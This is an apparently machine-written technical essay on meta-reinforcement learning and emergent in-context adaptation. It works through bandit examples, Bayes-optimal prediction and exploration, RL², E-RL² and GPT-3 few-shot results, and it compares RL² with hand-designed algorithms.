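# Meta-reinforcement learning and emergent in-context adaptation: when models improve at test time without being trained to

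## What it means for a trained network to learn at test time

Meta-reinforcement learning trains neural networks to be good at learning new tasks rather than at performing a single one. It aims to produce in-context adaptation, in which a network gets better at an unfamiliar task while working on it, without further training. Some networks have this ability because their training rewarded it, but it also appears in networks trained for something else, including language models that learned only to predict text. Researchers disagree about how much these two cases differ, partly because of the terms they use.

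### Weights, context and a machine with two levers

A neural network uses a large set of numbers, its weights, to turn an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights over many examples, and afterwards they normally stay fixed, but the input still varies. In a system that acts step by step, the input includes the context, which is a record of what the network has received and produced so far in the current run. Because the context grows, a network with fixed weights can behave differently late in a run than it did at the start.

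The standard toy example is the two-armed bandit, a gambling machine with two levers. Suppose the left lever pays one coin on 30% of pulls and the right lever on 80%, and a player who knows neither figure gets a hundred pulls. The coins are the reward, and the player's policy is the rule that turns everything seen so far into a probability of pulling each lever. One such policy is "Pull each lever ten times, then stay with the one that paid more often." The policy stays the same throughout the game, but a player who follows it goes from guessing to pulling the right lever. A network with frozen weights can learn in the same way, by applying a fixed rule to a growing input. In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016), a network learned to play bandits well, but it played at chance level when its input no longer included the reward from its previous pull.

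An episode is one attempt at a task, from reset to end. In a maze that would be one walk from the entrance; in the bandit, each pull counts as an episode. A trial is a series of episodes on the same task with memory kept between them, so here it is the hundred pulls on one machine. (Wang and colleagues use the words the other way round, with "episode" for the whole series and "trial" for the single pull.)

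Training uses many machines, drawn from a collection called the task distribution. In their simplest experiment, Wang and colleagues drew each lever's payout probability at random between 0 and 1. Task diversity, meaning how many different tasks there are and how widely they are spread, matters a good deal. If the better lever were on the right in every training machine, a network could score perfectly by always pulling right, regardless of the context. Relying on what training stored in the weights in this way is called in-weights learning. In-context learning is improvement that comes from the context while the weights stay fixed. It is called in-context reinforcement learning when the context is a record of actions and rewards.

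Learning happens in two loops: a slow outer loop that changes the weights over thousands of machines, and a fast inner loop that adapts to one machine within its hundred pulls. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) explains that ordinary reinforcement learning learns a policy, while meta-reinforcement learning learns the algorithm that produces policies. It adds that the outer loop needs far more data than ordinary training, and that the resulting inner loop may work poorly on tasks unlike those in the task distribution.

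### Two routes to the same ability

The first route writes the whole trial into the objective. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, and Wang and colleagues in the same year trained recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one step to the next. Both groups used ordinary reinforcement learning, which makes actions more probable when reward follows them. But they counted reward over the entire trial, and they cleared the network's internal state only when a new task began. Leaving out discounting within the trial, the weights θ are to maximise

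$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t} r^{(n)}_{t}\right],$$

where N is the number of episodes in a trial, the inner sum runs over the steps of one episode, and the average is over tasks from the distribution and over the agent's play. This is explicit meta-reinforcement learning.

A misleading start shows why the outer sum matters. Suppose the left lever, by luck, pays on two of its first three pulls. A player who knows only that all payout probabilities are equally likely should now value a left pull at 0.6 coins and a pull on the untried right lever at 0.5. If each pull is judged only by its own payout, left is the better choice. Over the remaining 97 pulls, however, staying with the left lever earns 58.2 coins on average, while trying the right lever once, then staying with it if it pays and returning to the left if it doesn't, earns 61.3. Trying the right lever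 loses a tenth of a coin on average on that pull but gains about three over the rest, and only an objective that sums across pulls credits the first pull with the later gain. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes this objective as effectively forcing the agent to learn a learning rule. "Forcing" is a little strong, since the objective rewards adaptation but the outer loop still has to find it.

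Designers can adjust how much credit an action gets for rewards in later episodes. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, give a language model three attempts at each task and scale down later rewards by a cross-episode discount, 0.6 by default. An action in the first attempt is therefore credited with 0.36 of the value of a success in the third. At a discount of zero, it gets no credit for finding information that helps later attempts. Beck and colleagues describe another option, which is to leave the first few episodes out of the sum of rewards so that the agent can take risks early on without lowering its score.

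The second route uses text prediction instead of trials. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained GPT-3, a 175-billion-weight model, to predict the next piece of text, then put worked examples of a task into its context. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, it scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. Brown and colleagues explained this with the same two loops. Ordinary text sometimes repeats a small task, as in a list of sums or translations, so learning to predict text includes practice at picking up a task from what came before. The bandit equivalent would be a network that learns to continue written records of people playing such machines. Given the record of a new machine, a good continuation would have the player keep pulling the lever that has been paying.

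The examples in the TriviaQA prompts probably taught the model more about the form of a good answer than about the facts, because an example question about one fact does not contain the answer to the next. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns new tasks from its context or recognises tasks from its training, and chose terms that cover both.

*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017) introduced MAML, a gradient-based variant. Its outer loop trains starting weights from which a few steps of gradient descent are enough for a new task. The inner loop runs those steps, so it changes the weights. A bandit player trained with MAML would update its weights after a batch of pulls.

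### Three questions inside the word "emergent"

Descriptions of both routes use the word "emergent", which conflates three questions: whether the designers intended the network to adapt, whether the training objective rewards adaptation, and whether the trained network contains a distinct learning algorithm. The answers can differ for the same system.

A LessWrong post, *matt botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, summarises an interview with Botvinick, one of Wang's co-authors. By its account, the DeepMind group did not set out to design a meta-learning algorithm in this early work. They trained a recurrent network on a series of related tasks and noticed, apparently to their surprise, that a second learning algorithm had appeared inside it. Some readers took this as evidence that learning algorithms emerge without being designed and are hard to avoid. Rohin Shah, an AI safety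 researcher, replied that the result follows from basic theory. Each run uses a new bandit whose better lever is hidden, so a policy that earns high reward has to depend on what has happened so far in the run. Shah's point seems right, but the group could still have been surprised, because they may not have intended the network to adapt even though their training objective rewarded it for doing so.

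GPT-3 is closer to the reverse. Brown and colleagues were looking for in-context learning. An earlier model had shown some of it, and they trained a much larger one to test whether the ability would grow with size. The training objective, however, was prediction error on text. *MAGE* (2026), a meta-reinforcement learning method for language agents, contrasts standard in-context learning, which "relies on emergent behaviors", with explicit training over a sequence of episodes. The contrast is fair if it allows that text prediction also rewards adaptation, since using earlier text lowers prediction error whenever that text helps predict what follows. Text prediction does not reward seeking out information, because the training text is the same whatever the model does.

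Behaviour alone cannot answer the question about mechanism. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argue this for optimisers in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an internal criterion, so whether something is an optimiser depends on what runs inside it. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in the bottle but is not an optimiser, because it does no searching. A learning algorithm can be much simpler than an optimiser. For the bandit, two running tallies and a comparison would be enough.

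In one formal sense, every network that uses its examples has a learning algorithm. *Universal Algorithm-Implicit Learning* (Woerner, Oh and Baumgartner, 2026) points out that any deterministic function from a set of examples and a new query to an answer defines a learning algorithm, because holding the examples fixed leaves a learned rule for answering queries. Whether a network has a distinct learning algorithm is therefore an interesting question only if "distinct" means that researchers can locate the procedure and tamper with it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses "emergence" in this mechanistic sense and asks for a feature or circuit that predicts the ability, an ablation that removes it, an intervention that restores it, and a reduced mathematical model that predicts the threshold at which it appears.

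Few systems have met that standard. In *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat the idea that the network runs a reinforcement learning algorithm internally as a hypothesis to explain its behaviour. For the early agents, they also mention a more modest hypothesis, that the network identifies which training task the new one resembles and acts as it would there. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) finds the theory unsettled even for fitting a straight line to points in the context. It cites transformers that learned least-squares regression but failed when the distribution of prompts shifted, a change that should not affect a network that actually computes least squares.

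The three questions have different answers for RL². Duan and colleagues wanted their network to adapt, and they trained it on reward summed over the whole trial, which rewarded adaptation, so its adaptation is not emergent in those two senses. But they did not design the inner algorithm. MAML uses gradient descent by design, whereas in RL² the outer loop finds the procedure that the network follows from the first pull to the hundredth. Woerner and colleagues call a system algorithm-explicit if its learning procedure is specified from outside and algorithm-implicit if the procedure arises from trained weights. By that criterion, RL² is algorithm-implicit, like GPT-3.

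Of the three properties, the objective is the only one anyone can identify from the training set-up, without asking the designers or examining the network's internals. The most workable definition is therefore that adaptation is emergent when no term of the training objective rewarded it separately. By this definition, GPT-3's adaptation is emergent and RL²'s is not.

### Telling learning from retrying

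The most direct measure of improvement is success at each attempt, the share of tasks that the agent solves on its first try, on its second, and so on. Many papers report cumulative success instead, the share of tasks solved at least once by a given attempt. Cumulative success can never fall, and it rises even when the agent learns nothing. Take a player with no memory who always pulls the left lever. The chance of a coin is 0.30 on every pull, but the chance of at least one coin after n pulls is 1 − 0.7ⁿ:

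| Pull | Success at this attempt | Cumulative success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.66 |

The right-hand column looks like a learning curve and is only the effect of more tries.

Real results need the same suspicion. Jiang and colleagues report that a small language model, before any training on the task, had solved 6.8% of puzzles in the box-pushing game Sokoban after one attempt, 9.8% after two and 12.9% after three. Independent retries with a constant 6.8% chance of success would have solved 13.1% after two attempts and 19.0% after three, so the rise is not evidence of learning. The shortfall doesn't show that the model got worse either, because puzzles differ in difficulty. If a model has a 60% chance of solving each puzzle in half of a set and no chance with the rest, retries without memory will solve on average 30%, 42% and 47% of the set after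 one, two and three attempts. With a 30% chance on every puzzle, they would solve 30%, 51% and 66%. A fair baseline therefore has to be run on the same tasks. For instance, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, sample the same model repeatedly with an empty context and count only improvement beyond that baseline.

The success rate at each attempt can be misleading when a run stops at the first success, as in Jiang and colleagues' set-up, because only unsolved puzzles get another attempt. Their model solved about 3.2% of the remaining puzzles on the second attempt and 3.4% of those still unsolved on the third, roughly half its initial rate, probably because it had already solved the easy ones.

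For bandits the usual measure is regret, the reward an optimal policy would have earned minus the reward the agent earned. Wang and colleagues compute it from expected payouts:

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\mu^{*}-\mu_{a_t}\right),$$

where μ* is the expected payout of the better lever and μ with the subscript aₜ that of the lever pulled at step t. On the machine above, each left pull adds 0.5. A player who chooses at random loses 0.25 per pull on average and has a regret of 25 after a hundred pulls, in a steady climb. The player who tries each lever ten times and then settles on the right one stops at 5. Learning shows up as a flattening curve, and mere repetition cannot produce it.

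Duan and colleagues note that maximising reward over a trial is equivalent to minimising regret, because the optimal reward on a given machine does not depend on the player. An agent cannot achieve zero regret, because it has to pull the worse lever a few times to find the better one. The best it can realistically do is play Bayes-optimally, which earns the highest average reward possible for an agent that knows the task distribution but not which machine it faces.

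None of these measures shows directly that the context is responsible. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) proposes a direct test, which changes the context while keeping the network and its current observation the same. For example, one could give the bandit player a record in which the left lever paid on eight of ten pulls and the right on two, then the same record with the levers swapped. A network that learns from its context should switch levers when the record changes. The change in behaviour counts as learning only if it earns more reward on the machine the record describes.

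## What theory predicts from the training objective

Every training objective has an optimum, the behaviour that would score best on it. For simple tasks, researchers can work it out mathematically before training. In sequence prediction, the optimal behaviour adapts, even though the objective has no separate term for adaptation. For agents, whose actions determine what they observe, the optimal behaviour depends on which episodes count towards the reward. Both results apply to the best possible network, which training may not find.

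### Why the best predictor adapts

The derivation for prediction comes from *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, by Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019). A task θ, such as a coin with some bias, is drawn with probability P(θ) and generates a sequence x of symbols. A predictor π sees the symbols one at a time and assigns probabilities to the next symbol, but it never sees θ. Its log loss on a symbol is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to that symbol, so a confident mistake produces a large loss.

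Adding up the log losses along a sequence gives −log π(x), where π(x) is the probability that the predictor gives to the sequence as a whole. The average over tasks and sequences is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell]=-\sum_{x}P(x)\log \pi(x),\qquad P(x)=\sum_{\theta}P(\theta)\,P(x\mid\theta).$$

The loss never refers to θ, so only the overall frequency P(x) of each sequence matters. The average splits into two parts:

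$$\mathbb{E}[\ell]=-\sum_{x}P(x)\log P(x)\;+\;\sum_{x}P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{\pi(x)}.$$

The first part depends only on the tasks, so the predictor can't affect it. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when π equals P. The best predictor is therefore P itself, the Bayesian mixture, which averages the predictions of all the tasks, weighted by how common each task is.

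A mixture sounds like a fixed average. But the prediction it makes for the next symbol, given the symbols so far, is

$$\pi^{*}(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t})=\sum_{\theta}P(\theta\mid x_{1:t})\,P(x_{t+1}\mid\theta,x_{1:t}),$$

and the weights in this sum are no longer the original P(θ). They are the posterior, the probability of each task in the light of the sequence so far. Tasks that predicted the sequence well gain weight and the others lose it, so the mixture adapts.

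If a coin's bias θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the sum becomes an integral. After k heads in n tosses, the posterior is proportional to θᵏ(1−θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, and the probability of heads on the next toss is the posterior mean, (k+1)/(n+2). This probability is 0.5 before any toss and 4/6, or about 0.67, after three heads in four tosses. By the same rule, the bandit player should expect 0.6 coins from a lever that paid on two of its first three pulls.

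Training rewards adapting to each coin only through the lower loss it produces. A predictor that always answers 0.5 has a loss of one bit on every toss. The mixture also has a loss of one bit on the first toss, but its average loss falls to 0.92 bits on the second and 0.83 on the fifth, and approaches 0.72, the average for a predictor that knows each coin's bias.

Ortega, Wang and colleagues also cite a standard bound on the extra loss from not knowing the task. Over a sequence of any length, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of a predictor given the true task θ* by at most log 1/P(θ*). With a thousand equally likely coins, this bound is about 10 bits. A million coins would raise it only to about 20 bits, so a wide range of tasks adds little to an ideal predictor's total loss.

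A network trained on log loss doesn't have to compute a posterior explicitly. Training samples many sequences and adjusts the weights to lower the average loss, and whatever updating the network does afterwards has to happen in its memory. For the coin, the memory needs only the number of heads and the number of tails, so heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads can lead to the same state. Ortega, Wang and colleagues trained a recurrent network with 20 memory cells on sequences of ten tosses. When they plotted its memory states, the states formed nearly the same lattice as the pairs of counts. (Proofs that particular transformer weights can carry out such updates concern mechanism and come later.)

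### Many tasks inside one stream

In the cases so far, somebody has prepared a collection of tasks and drawn sequences from it. Ortega, Wang and colleagues argue that a single endless stream of data can have the same effect, which they call spontaneous meta-learning. They consider a predictor with finitely many memory states and a data source with finitely many states. Because the stream never ends, the predictor's memory must return to at least one state infinitely often.

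We can cut the stream each time the memory returns to that state. Every piece then begins with the predictor in the same state, as if it had been reset, while the source may be in a different hidden state each time. That hidden state plays the role of θ. A learning rule that updates the predictor on a long enough window of the past is therefore training it on many short sequences from what are, in effect, many tasks.

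Suppose the source tosses one coin a few hundred times and then swaps it for another, and the predictor remembers only the last ten tosses. The same ten results will recur in its memory, sometimes while a fair coin is in use and sometimes while a biased one is. For the predictor, each recurrence starts a new task with an unknown coin.

The argument proves less than its name suggests. If the source strictly alternates heads and tails, every piece is the same task and there is nothing to adapt to. A modern network's memory is also so large that it might not repeat a state within any training run. Language-model training avoids this second problem because each training sequence starts with an empty context, while the text's author and subject vary between sequences.

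The loss of control does carry over. A designer who builds a task distribution chooses P(θ). In the single stream, the cuts depend on the predictor's memory and the hidden states depend on the source, so nobody chose the tasks or has a list of them. Ortega, Wang and colleagues warn that "we cannot easily control what will be meta-learned" and that the result could include undesirable properties, which they describe as an open problem in AI safety. They give no example of this happening.

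### Acting on an unknown task

A predictor of coin tosses sees the next toss regardless of its prediction, but a bandit player sees only the payout of the lever it pulled, so it has to decide which levers to learn about.

Beck and colleagues formalise this by treating the unknown task as a partially observed decision problem. The task's identity is hidden and stays the same throughout a trial, and the agent's only clues to it are the current state, its own last action and the reward that followed. The whole trial counts as one long episode of this problem. Known theory then implies that an optimal policy may need the entire history, or a summary that keeps everything relevant, such as the posterior over tasks.

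Adding the posterior to the state turns the problem back into an ordinary one, known as a Bayes-adaptive decision problem. Each action now changes both the agent's situation and its beliefs. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) points out that the optimal policy for this problem cannot earn more on average than an agent that knows the task from the start. A review, *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), gives the example of a racing car on a track of unknown slipperiness. The Bayes-optimal driver accelerates and brakes a few times to find out how slippery the track is, although this makes the first run slower.

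A machine with two arms can show when such a sacrifice increases total reward. Arm A always gives a reward of 0.5. With probability 0.4, arm B gives 1 on every pull, and otherwise it gives 0 on every pull. With a single pull, A is the better choice because its expected reward is 0.5, compared with 0.4 for B.

With two pulls, trying B first earns 0.4 on average and reveals whether B is good. If it is, the agent pulls B again and earns 1. If not, the agent switches to A and earns 0.5. The second pull therefore earns 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 on average, for a total of 1.1. Pulling A twice earns 1.0 and reveals nothing about B. An agent that knew from the start whether B was good would earn 1.4 on average, 0.3 more than the best an agent can do without knowing. The gap stays at 0.3 in longer trials, because one pull of B is enough to reveal whether it is good.

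If a discount γ scales down the reward from the second pull, trying B first is worth 0.4 + 0.7γ and pulling A twice is worth 0.5 + 0.5γ. Trying B first gives 0.1 less on the first pull but 0.2γ more on the second, so it is better only if γ exceeds 0.5. Jiang and colleagues use a default cross-episode discount of 0.6 when training language agents, and at that value trying B first is slightly better, at 0.82 versus 0.80.

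A longer trial lowers the threshold because the agent can use the same discovery more often. With three pulls, the threshold is about 0.37. If the discount factor is below one third, no trial is long enough, since even an endless series of discounted gains adds up to less than the initial loss of 0.1.

The optimal agent in this example would leave B untried on the last pull of a trial, however uncertain it still was about B, because it could no longer use what it learned. *VariBAD* (2019), which introduced a method for approximating Bayes-optimal behaviour with neural networks, makes the general point that a Bayes-optimal policy explores only as far as doing so raises the expected return within its horizon.

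### Where the reward falls

Counting only some episodes is a blunter way than discounting to change what an early action gets credit for. RL² counts every episode in the trial, whereas conventional training on isolated episodes gives an action no credit for later episodes. Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, proposed E-RL², a variant of RL² that sets the rewards from designated exploration episodes to zero when it updates the weights. The network still receives those rewards as input because it needs the information.

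Treating each pull as an episode, the three schemes give different values to the same behaviour:

| Pulls that count | B first, then the better arm | A both times | Try B first if its chance of being good exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only (isolated episode) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1/2 |
| Both (RL²) | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1/3 |
| Second only (E-RL²) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 |

RL² and E-RL² agree when B has a 40% chance of being good, but they differ when the chance is 10%. Trying B then raises the expected second payout from 0.5 to 0.55 but lowers the first from 0.5 to 0.1. An optimal RL² agent doesn't try B, while an optimal E-RL² agent does, because its objective ignores the first payout. The E-RL² agent would try B even if a bad arm cost ten coins instead of paying nothing. Beck and colleagues note that such exploration wastes resources when the risks materialise. E-RL² is therefore suited to simulators and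 other settings where a bad first attempt does no harm.

The isolated-episode row needs a qualification for tasks whose episodes last more than one step. A pull is a single step, but a maze episode has many, so an agent can explore early and use what it finds before the episode ends. Training on isolated episodes rewards this kind of exploration, but not exploration that only helps in later episodes.

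Two papers apply this reasoning to language models that work through a problem step by step. In *Beyond Markovian*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that under conventional reinforcement learning a policy that never backtracks can be optimal, because it can memorise the answer to each training problem. They also prove that adapting to feedback can greatly improve performance on new problems. In their example, four equally likely candidate answers lie at the ends of a tree's branches. A policy that cannot react to feedback finds the right one with probability 1/4, while a Bayes-adaptive policy tries the candidates in turn, rules out each one that earns no reward and always succeeds. Each extra level of the tree halves the first policy's chance of success, while the second still always succeeds, so the advantage can grow exponentially with the tree's depth.

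The conclusions of both theorems may not hold when their conditions aren't met. If training rarely repeats a problem, memorising answers doesn't help, and a model may earn more reward by checking its work even within an isolated episode. The four-answer example also needs a signal at test time that shows whether a candidate is wrong. Unit tests provide that signal for a program, but a mathematics question usually has no equivalent, so the model has to rely on its own checking.

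In *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) treat one long answer as a trial and each separate approach to the problem within it as an episode. The usual training rewards only a correct final answer, so all the reward comes at the end, much as in E-RL². They object that this gives equal credit to an answer that made steady progress and to one that wandered and succeeded by chance. Their method adds a bonus for each episode equal to the resulting change in the probability of eventually answering correctly. By analogy, a first pull of arm B would receive a bonus of 0.2, because it raises the expected value of the next pull from 0.5 to 0.7.

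They also describe E-RL² as pure exploration and RL² as pure exploitation. The second label is wrong for the optimal RL² policy, which tries arm B whenever the expected later gain makes up for the reward lost by trying it.

### When training stops short of exploring

Even where exploring is optimal, training may discourage a half-trained agent from doing it. Suppose a network on the two-arm machine has not yet learned to use what it sees, and always pulls A second. Trying B first then earns an average of 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, less than the 1.0 from pulling A twice, so the reward pushes the network away from B. Trying B first earns more only if the network repeats B more than half the time after seeing it succeed, but it can learn to do that only from runs in which it tried B.

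*Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (2020) accepts that maximising reward over the trial can in principle lead to optimal exploration, but identifies optimisation as the obstacle. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) reports this kind of optimisation failure in the leading methods for maximising cumulative reward. When exploring means giving up reward in early episodes, the agents get stuck not exploring at all.

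Stadie and colleagues saw something similar in Krazy World, a grid game in which the colours and rules change from task to task. Their RL² agents would reach one goal square and not look for others. E-RL² had the best final score in that game. The two-arm machine suggests why. If only the second pull counts, a network that always pulls A second earns 0.5 whichever arm it tried first, so training doesn't discourage trying B first before the network has learned what B is good for.

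Agents can also explore more than the optimal policy requires. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained a language model with 3 billion weights to estimate the value of each action from its context, and then removed all credit for later episodes by setting the cross-episode discount to zero. On three-armed bandits, the agent kept exploring and its performance did not fall much. But on Frozen Lake, a grid where the agent has to find a goal without falling into holes, it scored 0.670 when later episodes counted and 0.408 when they didn't, on a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect play scores 1.

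Rentschler and Roberts attribute the bandit result to what they call pseudo-Thompson sampling. When the context holds little evidence, the network's choice varies erratically with the exact contents of the context, which has much the same effect as choosing at random. The choice settles as evidence builds up. Two features of the experiment probably helped. First, even a purely greedy player switches arms after a failed first pull, because if all payout probabilities are equally likely at the start, the failed arm now has an expected payout probability of 1/3, while an untried arm has 1/2. Second, Rentschler and Roberts filled the context with the results of random actions before each test, so the agent did not have to gather all of its information itself.

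The result is consistent with the threshold of 0.5, which concerns what the objective rewards. But it shows that a discount of zero isn't enough on its own to prevent an agent from experimenting across episodes, at least when trying things has little downside and the agent's memory carries over.

### When a predictor has to act

Text prediction doesn't use episode rewards. A model trained to continue records of other agents' behaviour can still act if someone lets it carry out the actions it predicts. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that acting this way can go wrong even when the predictions are perfect.

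Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. The model learns from records of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that box. Since the model cannot see where the prize is, it correctly predicts that the expert will open each box with probability 1/2. When the model chooses for itself, it picks a box at random, say box 1, and that choice is added to its context. In every record it learned from, the opened box held the prize, so it now predicts a prize with certainty. The correct probability is still 1/2, because the model chose the box without knowing where the prize was.

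The mistake lies in how the model updates its beliefs. After an action a and a result o, the two candidate rules are

$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)\qquad\text{and}\qquad P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a).$$

The rule on the left treats the action as evidence about the task, which is correct when an informed expert chose the action. The rule on the right treats the action as an intervention, written do(a), and updates only on the action's result, which is correct for the model's own actions.

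In a longer example, the expert plays a bandit with five arms. The best arm pays with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25, and the expert picks the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. If the model pulls arm 3 and gets nothing, the failure is three-to-one evidence against arm 3 being the best. But if the model treats its own choice as the expert's, it also counts the choice as six-to-one evidence in favour, which makes the net evidence two to one in favour. Its belief that arm 3 is best then rises from 20% to 33%, when it should fall to about 8%.

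Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls under each rule. Under the mistaken rule, the player settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs. In one of these, it kept pulling that arm despite earning only five coins in 20 pulls, about what a bad arm pays. Under the correct rule, the player was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three runs.

The problem arises only if the demonstrator knew something the record doesn't contain. Otherwise, no action has a hidden reason, and the two rules give the same answer. A result from Duan and colleagues illustrates this. In their hardest bandit setting, with 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² earned 438.9 on average, against 463.7 for the Gittins index, a strategy designed to be Bayes-optimal when a discounted game goes on for ever. They then trained the same kind of network to copy the Gittins player's choices, and it matched that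 player's score. The Gittins player bases its choices only on past pulls and rewards, so its records contain exploration but no hidden knowledge. The experiment also shows that the network could represent a better strategy than the one reinforcement learning had found.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues expect the error to be negligible when observations provide a lot of information about the task, and large when they are ambiguous and the model cannot gather more. The same applies to language models, whose own sentences enter the context alongside the user's. A model that guesses what is on a menu may later treat its guess as information about the menu.

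One remedy is to let the model act during training while an expert who knows the task labels each step with the action they would have taken. The model is trained to predict the expert's action, but its own action goes into its memory. The expert must be available during training, because a fixed set of records cannot in general replace one. When the model departs from the recorded action, the record doesn't show what would have happened next. Reinforcement learning avoids the problem because the agent's own actions produce its training data.

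Even with the error corrected, copying informed experts leads to Thompson sampling rather than the best exploration. A Thompson sampler picks a task at random according to the posterior and acts as an expert would on that task. Ortega, Wang and colleagues note that this is optimal for predicting the expert but not for earning reward. On the two-arm machine, a Thompson sampler tries B first with probability 0.4, however many pulls remain. Over two pulls it earns about 1.02 on average, slightly more than the 1.0 from always pulling A but well short of the optimal 1.1.

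Beck and colleagues illustrate the shortfall with a robot chef that has to find the stove along a curved kitchen counter. The best search follows the counter until it reaches the stove. A Thompson sampler picks one likely spot and walks straight to it, and if the stove isn't there, it picks another spot in the next episode. It never searches along the counter, because it always acts as an expert would who already knew where the stove was.

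### How much of this a trained network inherits

The optimum is a useful guide to a trained network's behavior only if the network can represent it and training comes close to it. Ortega, Wang and colleagues assume both, and call the second assumption very strong. Regularities in the task make that assumption more plausible. Ten coin tosses can produce 1,024 different sequences, but a predictor of the next toss needs to distinguish only 11 cases, one for each possible number of heads. If the order of the tosses also mattered, the number of cases to learn would double with each toss. Sequences longer than any in training are also difficult because they put the network's memory into states not covered in training.

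Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, separate the part of the error that training can reduce from the part it cannot. For networks that estimate a function from examples in the context, under squared error, they use the identity

$$\text{in-context risk}=\text{Bayes gap}+\text{posterior variance}.$$

The posterior variance is the uncertainty that remains for the ideal predictor, and training cannot reduce it. For an estimate of the coin's bias, this variance is 1/12 before any toss and averages 1/36 after four. The Bayes gap is the distance between the trained network and that ideal predictor. For a simplified transformer that gives every example equal weight, Wakayama and Suzuki prove an upper bound on the gap that shrinks as the number and length of the training sequences grow. They also show that when training mixes several types of task,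 uncertainty about which type is present falls to zero exponentially fast as examples accumulate.

For language models, the theorem proves less than the paper's title suggests. The proof assumes that the examples are independent given the task and that their order doesn't matter, which is reasonable for a list of shuffled examples but not for an essay or a conversation. Trained models also depart from the Bayesian optimum in ways that experiments with training data show.

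The assumption about test tasks is the easiest to break in practice. If a predictor trained on coins with biases between 0.4 and 0.6 is given a coin that always lands heads, the mixture's estimate climbs towards 0.6 and stops there, even after a thousand heads, because no training coin had a higher bias. The predictor is still following the rule that was optimal in training. Similarly, an optimal agent for the two-arm machine will pull B first on a machine where a bad B does serious damage, if it can't see any difference between the two machines.

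Wakayama and Suzuki consider a milder change, in which the tasks stay the same but the inputs come from a different distribution. Their bound on the Bayes gap grows in proportion to the distance between the old and new distributions. Agents trained with RL² also often do poorly on unfamiliar tasks, but Beck and colleagues note that gradient-based methods such as MAML can still learn such tasks given enough data, because their inner loop is a general-purpose algorithm.

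Whether a particular network is near the optimum therefore has to be measured. A low average loss is weak evidence, since a network could match the Bayesian predictor on common sequences and differ from it on rare ones. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) uses sources simple enough that the ideal prediction can be calculated after every symbol. It compares a transformer with that ideal by its loss and by how its predictions change when the experimenters alter the source in a controlled way. For the coin, such a test would swap one head in a context of four tosses for a tail, and the predicted probability of heads should fall by exactly 1/6.

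## Experiments with agents trained to adapt

Only experiments can show how close a trained network comes to the best possible agent described by theory. The most direct experiments use agents deliberately trained to adapt. Some researchers rewarded the agent for its total score over a whole trial, as in RL². Others trained a network to imitate records of learning, without any reward. Both methods work on new tasks that resemble the training tasks, but become less reliable as the resemblance weakens.

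### RL² step by step

Training starts with a randomly drawn task, which the agent plays for several episodes. At each step, its recurrent network receives the current observation, the agent's last action, the reward that followed and a flag that marks the end of an episode. The network combines these with its hidden state, a list of 256 numbers that serves as its memory, and produces a new hidden state and a probability for each action.

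The hidden state carries over between episodes and resets when the next task begins. After each large batch of trials, Duan and colleagues adjusted the weights to raise the total discounted reward per trial. They used trust region policy optimisation, which limits how far each update can change the policy.

"RL²: Fast Reinforcement Learning via Slow Reinforcement Learning" compares RL² with hand-designed algorithms on bandits and on small random worlds. Each world has ten states and five actions, and an episode lasts ten steps. The agent has to discover where its actions lead and what rewards they give. The hand-designed algorithms were strong baselines, because the Bayesian ones were given the true task distribution and the others had their settings tuned for each test. The table gives the average total reward per trial. The greedy strategy always takes the action that looks best so far.

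| Task | RL² | Best hand-designed algorithm | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, 5 arms, 10 pulls | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 |
| Bandit, 10 arms, 100 pulls | 83.5 | 82.8 | 77.1 |
| Bandit, 50 arms, 500 pulls | 438.9 | 463.7 | 402.8 |
| Random worlds, 10 episodes | 156.2 | 150.2 | 134.8 |
| Random worlds, 50 episodes | 936.1 | 930.7 | 769.3 |
| Random worlds, 100 episodes | 1913.7 | 1973.9 | 1578.5 |

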